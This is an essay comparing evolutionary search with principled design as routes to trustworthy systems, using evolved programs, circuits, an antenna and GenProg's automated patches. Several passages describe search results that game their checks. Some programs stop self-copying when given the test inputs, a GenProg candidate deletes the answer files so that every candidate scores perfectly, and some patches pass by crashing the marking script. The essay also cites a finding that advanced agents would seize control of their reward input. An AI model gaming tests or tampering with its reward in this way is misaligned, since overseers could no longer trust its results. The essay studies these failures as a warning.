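# Exploratory engineering versus principled design as routes to trustworthy AI

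## What separates a system found by search from one derived from theory?

People find a *search-built system* by generating many candidates, measuring each one and keeping those that score well. The candidates may come from simulated evolution, from screening a library of chemicals or from training a neural network. A *theory-derived system* has a structure that follows from a model explaining in advance why it should work, such as a bridge whose builders calculated the cables from the mechanics of loads. Most real systems mix the two. Bridge designers try out variants, and people who train neural networks have reasons for the network structure they start with.

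A search needs a *selection test*, the measurement used to keep or drop candidates. A derivation needs a *specification*, an exact statement of what the system must and must not do. Whether people should rely on the resulting system also depends on its *operating conditions*, the range of inputs and surroundings in which they will use it. Its *assurance* is the evidence and argument that justify relying on it.

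### One sorting routine, found and derived

Sorting a list of numbers is a small enough task to work through by both search and theory. O'Neill, Nicolau and Agapitos (2014), in *Experiments in Program Synthesis with Grammatical Evolution*, tried to evolve a sorting routine in Python. They used genetic programming, in which a computer generates a population of random programs, scores them, and breeds the next generation by recombining and randomly altering the better ones. They ran each candidate on five lists of 8 to 20 numbers and scored each result by the fraction of all possible pairs of numbers that were in the right order, so a partly sorted list earned partial credit.

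O'Neill and colleagues' search found no working sorting program when it could use only loops, comparisons, assignments and small constants, even after they raised the population from 500 programs to 10,000. They then added a ready-made operation that swaps two items in the list. With that operation and nested loops allowed, all 100 runs succeeded. The two successful programs they print both appeared in the tenth generation.

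One of the two programs contains a leftover expression that subtracts zero from a number. Without it, the program goes through each position *i* in the list from first to last. For each *i*, it goes through every position *j* from first to last and swaps the two items whenever the item at *j* is larger than the item at *i*.

The sorting procedure looks like a mistake. On the list 2, 3, 1, the first pass gives 3, 2, 1, which is backwards. The second pass restores the original list, and the third gives 1, 2, 3. Tests on five lists are weak evidence that the procedure always sorts correctly. None of the lists contains a repeated or negative number, and none has fewer than eight entries. The test included only one of the roughly 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible orderings of twenty different numbers, and O'Neill and colleagues offer no proof that the procedure works on the rest.

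A derivation instead begins with the specification that the output must contain exactly the items of the input, with no item smaller than the one before it. One plan is to keep the front of the list in order and extend that ordered part one item at a time. A single item is already in order. If the first *k* items are in order, moving the next item left past every larger one puts the first *k* + 1 items in order. No items are lost, because they only change places. Repeating this step until the list runs out sorts the whole list. Programmers call this insertion sort, and the proof, by induction, holds for a list of any length, including lists with repeats and negative numbers.

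The evolved program is insertion sort in an unfamiliar form, and nearly the same proof covers it. Its first pass brings the largest number to the front. Suppose that after some pass the first *k* positions are in order and position *k* holds the largest number in the whole list. On the next pass, *i* is *k* + 1, and *x* is the item at that position. As *j* runs through the first *k* positions, the program leaves items no larger than *x* in place, swaps *x* with the first larger item, and shifts the remaining larger items along by one. This puts the largest number at position *k* + 1, and nothing moves for the rest of the pass because no item exceeds it. The ordered part has therefore grown by one, with the largest number still at its end, so the whole list is in order after the last pass.

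### Origin, understanding and checking

How people found a design, how well they understand its *mechanism* (the internal parts and interactions that produce its behaviour) and how they checked it are separate questions. Arguments about trustworthiness often conflate them, treating "evolved" as "mysterious" and "designed" as "verified". The sorting program was found by blind search, yet a paragraph of reasoning is enough to explain it completely and prove it correct, and the program's origin does not weaken the proof.

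Understanding how a system works can also remove grounds for trusting it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, describes an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune in which evolved neural networks had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Some networks scored very well with almost no internal connections, ignoring most of their sensor input. Inspection showed that the experimenters had always presented food and poison in strict alternation, and the networks simply reversed whatever had happened last. This discovery left the scores unchanged but removed the reason to expect good behaviour anywhere else. The experimenters fixed the problem by shuffling the order.

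Design guarantees neither full understanding nor correctness. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, the engineer Eric Drexler gives the example of a mobile phone's computer chip, which people designed but no one alive fully comprehends. An error can also go unnoticed in a system whose principles everyone understands. In 1997 Robert Feldt applied evolution to the control of the gear that stops aircraft landing on a carrier, and as Lehman and colleagues recount, near-perfect solutions appeared suspiciously fast. When the braking force grew too large for the computer to store, the number rolled over to zero, so the simulator treated a force that would have wrecked the aircraft as no force at all. The simulator was based on textbook mechanics, but no one had thought to check how it handled forces that large.

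### Four kinds of guarantee

Every guarantee is relative to something, and the differences between kinds of guarantee lie mostly there.

A *proof guarantee* is a theorem that a system meets its specification in every case covered by a stated model. For the sorting program, the model assumes, among other things, that comparisons between numbers give the right answer, the list fits in memory, and no other program alters the list during the sort. These assumptions are so ordinary that they are easy to miss. The program meets its specification without exception when they all hold, but if one fails, the theorem no longer applies, even though it is still true.

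A *statistical guarantee* is a bound on how often a system fails, inferred from trials and valid for conditions like those tested. If someone ran the sorting program on 1,000 lists drawn at random and saw no errors, they could say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 lists drawn in the same way. The bound would not cover lists from elsewhere. The five lists in the Dublin experiment do not support even a bound of this limited kind. O'Neill and colleagues chose them by hand, and the search kept the program because it passed them, so passing them again is not independent evidence.

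A system's track record is usually imprecise evidence, because no one has counted the trials or written down the conditions. Years of use without complaint are still good evidence if users would have noticed failures and if future use resembles past use.

In expert argument, someone who knows the field examines a design and gives reasons for or against trusting it. Its strength depends on the premises and the examiner's competence, which makes it the hardest kind of evidence to grade. But it can catch problems that a measurement misses. In another case collected by Lehman and colleagues, Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions. The results scored very well on a standard geological measure, but an expert who looked at them said that nobody with even slight experience of seismic data could mistake them for a solution.

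Either route can lead to more than one kind of guarantee, but each makes some kinds easier to get. Someone who derives a sorting algorithm has most of a correctness proof by the time the program exists, while someone who evolves one has a performance score and must do separate work to get a stronger guarantee.

### Why selection favours anything that raises the score

In an evolutionary search, candidates with higher scores leave more descendants. Nothing else about a candidate affects its survival, so any feature that raises the score tends to spread, including ones the experimenter never imagined and would have forbidden. Lehman and colleagues say the gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners".

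A clear example comes from GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs by repeatedly changing them and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. The score O'Neill and colleagues describe also rewarded order without checking that the original numbers were still there. The two programs they print keep every number only because all they do is swap numbers.

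Search frequently produces unintended solutions because they are often simpler than the intended ones, and random variation reaches simple solutions sooner. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would develop limbs or snake-like motion, but he got tall, rigid towers that fell over. Falling was a simpler solution than walking because it required only height, not the coordinated movement of many joints. Sims fixed the test by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

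Fixing a score in this way can work, but the new score can also reward the wrong behaviour. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and at first measured how high their centre of gravity rose, which rewarded some creatures for being tall and standing still. He then changed the measure to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some of the new creatures improved nearly tenfold. Each had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and instead of jumping it toppled head first so that its foot swung up into the air.

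When a safety check decides which candidates survive, the same pressure leads the population to adapt to the check. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested every mutant in isolation and deleted any that outpaced its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a time, then began to rise, because the test always used the same inputs and the surviving programs stopped copying when they received them. He randomised the inputs, but programs that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time could still pass by luck. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates down each line of descent in the real environment.

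Proving that a program meets its specification doesn't protect against a badly chosen specification. If the specification for a sorting program required only that the output be in order, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, and the proof would take one line. A search is more likely than a person to arrive at such a program, because only the score guides it. A person deriving a sort knows what sorting is for without being told, and so has no reason to consider the empty list.

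### Two meanings of "exploratory engineering"

"Exploratory engineering" sounds like a name for building by trial and search, and some computing researchers used "exploratory" in roughly that sense. *Papers on Interlisp D* (1983), about a programming system that grew out of AI research, defines exploratory programming as "the conscious intertwining of system design and implementation". Programmers wrote something, ran it, and found out what they wanted as they went. Sheil, in *Power Tools for Programmers*, likewise described writing AI programs as more a problem of exploration than of implementation.

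Drexler uses the term exploratory engineering in nearly the opposite sense, for the theoretical study of things that nobody can yet build. Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes* reproduces his three rules from the book: explore systems of kinds that current tools cannot make, ask only questions that current science can answer, and think like an engineer. His standard example, quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), is spaceflight. Early in the twentieth century no one could make a large aerospace vehicle, but the physics of rockets was well understood and engineers could estimate the strength and weight of big aluminium structures. Those who did the calculations were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit. They derived this without test flights, whereas a search relies on trials and has no derivation.

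The rocket pioneers' results were also limited, because they could show only that a machine was possible. Drexler points out that a design amounts to a claim that some possible system can do a given thing, which a single working example proves, and that an engineer can absorb a poorly understood 10% error by adding a 50% margin. A safety claim is usually that *no* input within the operating conditions leads to disaster. Showing that a machine is possible falls far short of showing this about any particular machine.

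In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) said they were extending Drexler's term to the mathematical analysis of idealised AI systems. They argued that formal methods and testing apply only to particular systems that already exist, whereas one can reason about a whole class of future systems from its mathematical form. They focused on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that considers every computable way the universe might be and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The original model is uncomputable, so they considered only finite variants. Among other results, they reported Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's finding that several kinds of advanced agent would maximise reward by taking control of the input that delivers it. GenProg once produced a similar but cruder behaviour with no theory involved, when a candidate program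 deleted the files holding the correct answers. The scoring code then had nothing to compare against and gave perfect marks to that program and all the other candidates.

### Specify and prove, or run and debug

Computer scientists were arguing over the two routes well before neural networks dominated AI. In *Does AI have a methodology different from Software Engineering?* (1986), Partridge and Wilks named the opposing methods SPIV (specify, prove, implement, verify) and RUDE (run, understand, debug, edit). Advocates of SPIV included Edsger Dijkstra, who had written in 1972 that the only effective way to raise confidence in a program significantly was to prove convincingly that it was correct. Partridge and Wilks thought AI researchers actually worked by RUDE. They placed SAT, the practical engineer's compromise, between the two. It gives up the proof but keeps a complete specification, so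 that every run of the program can be definitively judged right or wrong.

They argued against both SPIV and SAT on the grounds that some problems cannot be completely specified. Their leading example was natural language. Wherever one draws the boundary around the meaningful sentences of English, they argued, ordinary speakers will go on to say meaningful things outside it. If they are right, no theorem can cover the whole task, because the task cannot be stated exactly. They added that nobody could point to a useful AI program that people trusted because of a proof. Unlike the argument about specification, this claim depended on the state of the art in 1986, so later work could overturn it.

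Instead of correctness they proposed "adequacy", by which they meant roughly the absence of major inadequacies in performance. They conceded that programs built this way would seem bound to be inferior to proved ones wherever proof was possible, and that a version of RUDE that yielded reliable software was "not close at hand". Not everyone accepted that AI was a special case. Partridge (2010), in *Is AI special in regard to its methodology?*, summarises the view of Needham, who compared AI with chemical engineering, found no real difference and advised the field to stop worrying about foundations.

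RUDE differed from automated search, however, because a person had to understand each failure before editing the program. Partridge and Wilks thought a random search was unlikely to succeed. Automated search removes that person, so it also removes the step where somebody learned why the program worked.

By contrast, the later *MIRI's Approach*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that trial and error has produced many useful AI applications but denies that it could give enough confidence in a superintelligent agent before testing of the agent begins. Both positions can be right, in which case some systems are too open-ended to specify completely and too dangerous to develop by trial and error.

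## What happened when circuits were evolved instead of designed?

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, ran an automated evolutionary search for electronic circuits, which he describes in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. The search ran without anyone working out why each failure happened, and it followed none of the strict rules engineers normally use to keep circuits predictable. It produced a working circuit, but for some time nobody could explain how it worked.

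### Thompson's experiment

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite at any time. His chip had a 64-by-64 grid of cells, and he used a 10-by-10 corner. Each cell can combine signals from its four neighbours in a simple logical operation, such as AND or OR, and pass on the result. Eighteen bits configure each cell, so a string of 1,800 bits describes a whole circuit of 100 cells. There are more than 10<sup>541</sup> such strings. None of them can damage the chip, so the search could test any of them.

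The task was to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding the output at a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the incoming wave against a clock or a resistor and capacitor, but Thompson provided neither. The cells pass signals on in a few nanoseconds, and many people thought they couldn't be made to distinguish periods about 100,000 times longer.

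He started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, fed it ten half-second bursts of tone (five of each frequency, in random order) and measured the average output voltage during each burst. Each string's score was the gap between the average voltages for the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged, and the other 49 came from recombining and mutating the higher-ranked strings. Each trial took about five seconds, and the whole run took two to three weeks.

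Much of the work went into designing the score. In earlier attempts, Thompson had checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, and the search failed because small improvements did not raise the score. The search also got stuck on useless circuits that simply connected the input to the output, because these gave slightly different readings for the two tones. Thompson gave such circuits a score of zero by weighting the two readings by factors that differed by less than 1%.

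The best of the first 50 circuits put out 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best circuit was more or less copying its input. Around generation 2,550 it was producing waveforms that Thompson says would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500 the behaviour looked right except for occasional spikes, which disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000 and kept the best circuit. It also handled tones that had not been used during evolution, and its output stayed high for anything above 4.5 kHz and low for anything below 1.6 kHz.

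### Thirty-two cells, some of them unconnected

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that picked a cell at random, held its output at a constant 0 or 1, and ran the test again. If the score did not drop, the cell stayed frozen and the program moved on to another. This failed in one corner of the circuit, where freezing any single cell did too little harm for the test to detect, but the small losses added up until the circuit was plainly worse. Thompson had to finish the search by eye, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

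Thompson could not freeze the remaining thirty-two cells without worsening the circuit's performance. Some of these cells had no connected path to the output. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the shared power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

Retellings tend to exaggerate the role of the disconnected cells. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) reports that the circuit had 37 working cells, and that disabling any one of five disconnected cells destroyed the chip's ability to tell the tones apart. In Thompson's own account, freezing one of the unconnected cells in the top-left corner had only a small effect, adding stray pulses to the output or a short delay before it switched. Freezing the one at the bottom right severely impaired the circuit. That cell's own output wasn't connected to anything, but two working connections passed through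 the cell.

### Heat, cold and a change of place

The chip's temperature stayed within about 5 °C of 31 °C during the search, and the finished circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At each extreme, the output for one of the two tones flicked to the wrong voltage for a small fraction of the time. The circuit could keep time only by using the electrical properties of its own parts, which change with temperature.

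Thompson also loaded the final population of circuits onto a different region of the same chip. The best circuit's score dropped by about 7%, but another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back to the original corner, the leading circuit again lost some of its score, and a different one worked perfectly.

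The circuit's score dropped by only 7% on a second chip of the same type, but even specialists have overstated the failure. Paul Layzell, a colleague of Thompson's at Sussex, writes in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (1998) that the circuit "failed to work" on another chip or on another area of the same one. The drop would still matter in a product, because the score measures the average gap between two voltages, and a device that needs a clean signal can't tolerate even brief flickers.

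### Circuits that used the room around them

Test equipment cannot reach the inner parts of Thompson's chip, so Layzell built a board of about 1,500 electronic switches that could connect plug-in transistors in almost any arrangement and let him probe any point. One of the first things he evolved on it was a NOT gate, which turns a high input into a low output and a low input into a high one. It worked almost perfectly even though it didn't use the 0-volt supply line, which it should have needed to work at all. Current was reaching 0 volts through the oscilloscope Layzell was using to watch the output, and the gate stopped working when he unplugged it.

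The same gate's scores barely changed when Layzell swapped its transistors for others. So it depended heavily on one accidental condition in the laboratory but hardly at all on which transistors he used, and he could not have learned this from its score.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, reports 20 attempts to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Each run used ten transistors and no capacitors, with a target frequency of 25 kHz. Ten runs succeeded, coming within 1% of the target. When the experimenters replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency shifted by as much as 30%.

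Some of the other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. A network of transistors almost never starts to oscillate by chance, so Layzell had rewarded any strong output signal, even noise, to get the search moving. These circuits put out a faint, wavering signal, apparently by amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The waves were steady enough over the two milliseconds of each measurement to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The output voltage of many of these circuits rose when somebody brought a hand close.

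Bird and Layzell also describe oscillators that stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering of the mains. The circuits didn't need the iron to run. Once the experimenters had loaded a circuit onto the board again, it ran whether the iron was on or off. It failed only if they set the switches in a different order from the original. Bird and Layzell think the oscillation depended on some starting condition, perhaps a stored charge, that arose only from that sequence, and that a tiny disturbance in the voltage supply was enough to upset it.

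### Why a simulation would have missed all this

A simulation contains only what its programmers put into it. To simulate the evolved radio, they would have had to include radio waves, the computers emitting them and the circuit board's ability to act as an aerial. Nobody setting out to evolve an oscillator would have thought of any of these. Bird and Layzell argue that such omissions are unavoidable, because a simulation that tried to include every physical influence would never finish running.

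Their own attempts support this. When they simulated the successful oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits, the simulated versions did not oscillate. The circuit that relied on the oscilloscope worked in simulation only after they added a resistance to represent the instrument. They already suspected the oscilloscope by then, so the simulation could only confirm their explanation.

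Layzell adds that standard circuit simulators assume conventional arrangements of transistors and model those most accurately. A search free to wire transistors together in any way will soon try other arrangements, where the models are less accurate. Searching in a simulator therefore replaces accidents of the laboratory with errors in the model, like the one in Feldt's aircraft-braking simulator.

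### What engineers give up to make circuits predictable

Thompson explains that an engineer could not have designed his circuit on paper because doing so would have taken equations for the electrical and magnetic interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it at once. Engineers avoid needing such equations by dividing a system into parts they can understand separately and restricting how the parts affect one another. They then treat each group of parts as a single part and repeat the process at the next level up.

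A clock is one of these restrictions. Each logic gate on a chip is a small, powerful amplifier whose output can pass through any voltage between low and high. In most digital designs, signals can loop back only on the tick of a clock, by which time the gates have settled at low or high. Engineers can then ignore voltages and reason with ones and zeros.

Much of the assurance also depends on the separation between parts. If the parts affect each other only through their intended connections, engineers can test them one at a time and work out what the whole will do, and a theorem about the logic diagram will hold for the physical chip. Thompson's circuit has a logic diagram too, but the diagram leaves out the influences between unconnected cells and the voltages between logic 0 and 1, so we could conclude little about the chip from a proof based on it.

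This predictability requires extra components, as Layzell's example of the BC109 transistor shows. Its amplification is typically about 350 but ranges from 200 to 800 between individual transistors. Someone who knows the exact figure for a particular BC109 can build an amplifier around it with two resistors, but that amplifier will fail with a different BC109. The standard design works with any BC109 whose amplification is above a minimum, and needs roughly four times as many external components.

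In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson (1999) hypothesizes that conventional methods stay within restricted regions of the possible circuits, so engineers never consider most of the rest. His 32-cell circuit is some evidence for this. He thinks a human designer would have needed much more silicon to solve the same problem, but admits that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong.

### Learning enough about a circuit to rely on it

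Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* concludes from Thompson's work that a circuit people cannot fully understand or re-create is hard, perhaps impossible, to verify fully. But someone who wants to use a circuit usually has narrower questions, such as whether it will keep working. Even a simple circuit with feedback can run normally for a long time and then abruptly change its behaviour, which a search that tests each candidate for five seconds would miss.

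Thompson and Layzell later analyzed the tone circuit to try to answer that question. They found that the output changed only when the input fell from high to low, and that it depended on how long the input had just been high. The output was correct within 200 nanoseconds of the fall. Yet the circuit appeared inactive while the input was high. Every feedback loop settled into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds, and the chip's power consumption dropped to its resting level. They also built a detector on the chip to catch pulses too brief to observe from outside, and it caught none.

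So something was recording elapsed time while the circuit was static. Thompson and Layzell never established what it was, and the circuit did not work in simulation or when they rebuilt it from separate components. Bird and Layzell mention stray capacitance, an unintended ability of the chip's parts to store charge, as a possibility. Thompson and Layzell did work out how the rest of the circuit turned this small effect into a clean output. They also found that the unconnected cells lie along the routes of signals whose exact delays matter, and that interfering with the cells changes those delays.

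The finding that the circuit goes still helps predict its long-term behaviour. Each time the input goes high, the loops return to the same fixed logical state. This happens thousands of times a second at these frequencies, so a slow drift into another pattern of behaviour is very unlikely. That is a good argument that the circuit would stay stable over years of operation, even though the researchers could not say how it kept time. The argument does not cover a hotter room or a different chip. Anyone relying on the circuit in those conditions would need either the missing explanation or more tests.

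### Evolving for a range of conditions

The tone circuit worked across the temperatures it had been exposed to during the search and adapted quickly to a new patch of silicon. Thompson took this as a hint that more varied testing would produce a more dependable circuit. He proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at once, from different production batches and at different temperatures and voltages. A circuit that relied on the quirks of one chip would score badly on the others. He did not promise that this would work, since no set of ten chips covers every combination of conditions. Layzell thought it was the only practical way to make circuits work across a wide temperature range without fixing design rules in advance, but worried that it would also exclude some of the physical effects that made evolved circuits interesting.

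Later experiments support the idea on a small scale. In *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*, Garvie, Flascher and colleagues evolved robot-control circuits that worked in several areas of a chip instead of one. For most of their work, they connected the real chip to a simulated robot and added as much noise to the simulated motors and distance sensors as they had measured in the real ones. The controllers also worked in the physical robot, despite a poor camera.

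Kim, Wong and Lipson (2009), in *Automated synthesis of resilient and tamper evident analog circuits*, evolved circuits that could withstand partial short-circuits and partial disconnections at any point. These circuits needed about as many components as ordinary evolved circuits, so robustness doesn't always require extra parts. The researchers also looked for circuits that would react strongly to any change in their surroundings, which could be used to detect tampering. A search can therefore select for or against fragility, which is not inherent in evolved circuits.

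A circuit can also be re-evolved when conditions change. Tech Briefs reports a simulated AND gate, evolved for 27 °C, whose response deteriorated as the temperature rose to 180 °C. A further search at 180 °C recovered nearly correct behaviour. Re-evolution is more useful for a device that can be taken out of service during the search than for one that must keep working as it heats up.

All of this evidence comes from trials. If a circuit evolved by Thompson's plan worked well on a fair sample of new chips from the same factory as the ten used in the search, those results would support a statistical guarantee for the factory's other chips. Good results on the original ten would not support that guarantee.

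### An evolved antenna in space

NASA took an evolved design well beyond the laboratory in its Space Technology 5 mission. The mission's three satellites, each about half a metre across, needed antennas to communicate with the ground. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved the antenna's shape in simulation. Each candidate was a short list of instructions for building a bent wire, such as to go forward a certain distance and then turn by a certain angle. The score measured how strongly and evenly the antenna would radiate in the required directions and how well it matched the radio's electronics.

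Their first design had four identical arms and met the requirements. While it was being tested to qualify for flight, the mission moved to a much lower orbit, so the antenna also had to work in directions from straight up to 40 degrees off vertical. A four-armed antenna's symmetry gives it a blind spot straight up, so searching more four-armed shapes would not have helped. The team switched to a single arm, changed how the search scored designs, ran it again, and had a new prototype within a month.

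Linden and colleagues tested the new antenna in an anechoic chamber, a room lined to absorb stray radio waves, at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, and it met the requirements. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA summary, records that the mission approved the design and that flight-qualified copies went onto the spacecraft, which launched on 22 March 2006. They were the first computer-evolved hardware in space. On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair that a contractor had designed conventionally. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for the conventional one.

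The antenna, a bent wire that an expert would be unlikely to draw, looks as odd as Thompson's circuit, but it was far easier to check. Engineers didn't have to explain its shape, because its requirements were a short list of numbers and they could measure its radiation in the directions that mattered. The simulator was based on the physics of radio waves around a wire, which is well understood. The final check used measurements of the antenna in a chamber, which would probably have revealed if the design relied on an error in the simulator.

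## How far can a program be trusted because it passes its tests?

A program is harder to check than the evolved antenna because it may receive far more inputs than anyone could try. Programmers test it on a sample of inputs whose right answers they know, and they usually treat it as finished if it passes every test. When a search uses those same tests to decide which programs to keep, passing them is much weaker evidence that the program is correct. Research on automatic program repair gives an idea of how much weaker.

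### Breeding programs

Genetic programming, the method behind the evolved sorting routine, often represents a program as a tree. In the tree for (*x* + 3) × *x*, the multiplication is at the top, with one branch for *x* + 3 and another for *x*. Mutation replaces a randomly chosen branch with a new random one. Crossover swaps branches between two parents. If the parents are (*x* + 3) × *x* and (*x* − 1) + 5, swapping *x* + 3 for *x* − 1 gives (*x* − 1) × *x* and (*x* + 3) + 5. Whole branches move together, so the offspring are still programs a computer can run.

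John Koza, who did much to establish genetic programming, defended the method by counting its successes. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) lists 76 results that met at least one of eight criteria, such as being patentable or matching the best human solution to a long-standing problem. Thirty-one reproduced the function of a patented invention, infringed a patent or amounted to a patentable new invention. In one run, the best design in the first generation was a single lens that roughly focused the light. The run ended with a four-lens system that met all the requirements and infringed a patent from 1940.

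One sorting network for seven items is a fixed sequence of 16 steps that each compare two items and swap them if they are in the wrong order. Tests can prove whether such a network works. Suppose it left a larger number ahead of a smaller one. If we replaced every number in the input at least as large as the larger one with 1 and all the others with 0, the network would leave a 1 ahead of a 0. A network that correctly sorts all 128 lists of seven zeros and ones therefore sorts every list of seven numbers.

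Few programs have a shortcut like this, and none of Koza's criteria concerns how a result behaves on untested inputs. His list also includes an early version of GenProg, a 2009 entry on automatic software repair that won a gold award in the field's annual competition for human-competitive results. GenProg is the tool that, when used to repair a sorting program, once made it return an empty list.

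### Fifty-five repairs at $7.32 each

GenProg tries to repair a faulty program, given some tests that the program passes and at least one that it fails. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, describes a version that evolves patches instead of whole programs. Each patch is a list of edits, which can delete a statement, insert a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the same program, or replace one statement with another. GenProg mostly edits statements that run during the failing tests, and gives those that also run during passing tests a tenth of the weight of the others. Crossover joins the lists of edits from two parent patches and drops each edit with a probability of one-half. GenProg scores each patch by the tests that the edited program passes, with double points for tests that the original program failed.

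Le Goues and colleagues ran GenProg on 105 defects in eight open-source programs with a total of 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. They reported repairs for 55 defects. On average, a repair took 96 minutes of computing and cost $7.32. The work won a bronze award in the 2012 competition, according to SIGEVO's *Scalable Human Competitive Software Repair*. The researchers compared two patches in detail with the human fixes and judged them functionally equivalent. They had not inspected all 318 distinct patches, and they said developers would need to check patches before using them.

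### Five correct patches out of 414

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) inspected the 414 patches that GenProg's developers had reported. Only 110 gave the right output on the tests used to select them, and only five were correct. Those five repaired two of the 105 defects. Le Goues and colleagues had compared two of the patches with human fixes. One was among the five correct patches, and the other came from a run in which people had supplied hints about the repair.

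304 patches had failed their own tests without anyone noticing. For libtiff, an image-processing library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, whatever image it produced. For the programming language PHP, the testing software used the patched version of PHP to run the script that marked the patch, so a patch could interfere with its own marking. Some patches passed by crashing the script, because the testing software counted the crash as a success.

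These failures resemble the GenProg stories in Lehman and colleagues' collection. But the editors picked 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how common such failures are. Qi and colleagues could calculate a rate because they examined all of GenProg's reported patches for a fixed set of defects. About 95% of the patches that actually passed their tests were wrong.

Although some of the code looked complicated, 104 of those 110 patches only removed a piece of the program's functionality. Qi and colleagues therefore built Kali, a repair tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes statements, makes functions return early, or forces a program to always take the same branch at a decision point. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg.

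Some of the deletions did harm. In libtiff, a faulty check against oversized numbers was rejecting valid input. GenProg removed the check, which reopened a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code on the machine. A patch to the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

### A wrong patch that passes every test

Deleting code can make a program pass its tests without making it correct. Suppose a two-line program gives the number of days in February. The first line returns 29 if the year divides by 4, and the second returns 28 otherwise. The program is wrong about 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it divides by 400. Its three tests are the years 2023, 2025 and 1900, all with the correct answer 28, so it fails only the test for 1900. If the first line is deleted, the program always returns 28, which passes all three tests but is wrong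 for every leap year.

Deleting the first line makes the program answer 28 every time, so it passes all three tests. But the patched program gives the wrong answer for 2024, which the original got right. Over the calendar's 400-year cycle, the original program is wrong for 3 years and the patched one for 97.

Adding 2024 to the tests rules out the deletion, but a patch that returns 28 when the year is exactly 1900 would still pass and would give the wrong answer for 2100. If 2100 is also added, a patch that returns 28 for every century year passes all five tests but fails for 2000. Each new test eliminates some wrong patches but leaves others that the search could find.

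Qi and colleagues corrected the faulty test scripts, added a test to expose each wrong patch that had passed, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, all wrong. They added tests to catch those too, and on the next run GenProg produced no patches. The better tests stopped GenProg from reporting false repairs without helping it find real ones.

This was partly because GenProg often could not generate a correct patch. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces* (2016) notes that two later tools, SPR and Prophet, used edits GenProg could not make when they correctly repaired defects it had got wrong. Also, most of the defects had only one failing test, so a near miss scored no better than the original program. Thompson's early circuit searches had failed for the same reason.

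### Why the same tests work better for people

Human developers rely on test suites every day, usually with good results. Passing the tests is stronger evidence that a program is right when fewer wrong candidates could also have passed. Suppose a developer's fixes are right 80% of the time and the tests let through one wrong fix in ten. Of 100 fixes, the 80 right ones pass along with 2 wrong ones, so a fix that passes is right about 98% of the time.

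Now suppose a search tries 10,000 patches, only one of them right, and the tests are twenty times stricter, letting through one wrong patch in 200. About 50 wrong patches pass along with the right one, so a patch that passes has only about a 2% chance of being right.

These figures are made up, but Qi and colleagues give a similar explanation. Developers understand the program they are repairing and want it to work, so they rarely propose incorrect patches that a weak test suite would miss. Some of that background can also improve an automated search. Prophet learned the features of successful human patches and used them to decide which candidates to try first. It correctly repaired 14 of the 105 defects. Much of the improvement over GenProg probably came from a wider choice of edits, since SPR had already repaired 12.

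### Patches written by language-model agents

Language-model agents are AI systems that can read a program, edit it and run its tests without supervision. The models are trained on a great deal of human code, so one would expect a larger share of their passing patches to be correct than of GenProg's. Researchers often measure these agents on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects. An agent "resolves" a problem if its patch passes certain tests from the files the human developers changed when they fixed it.

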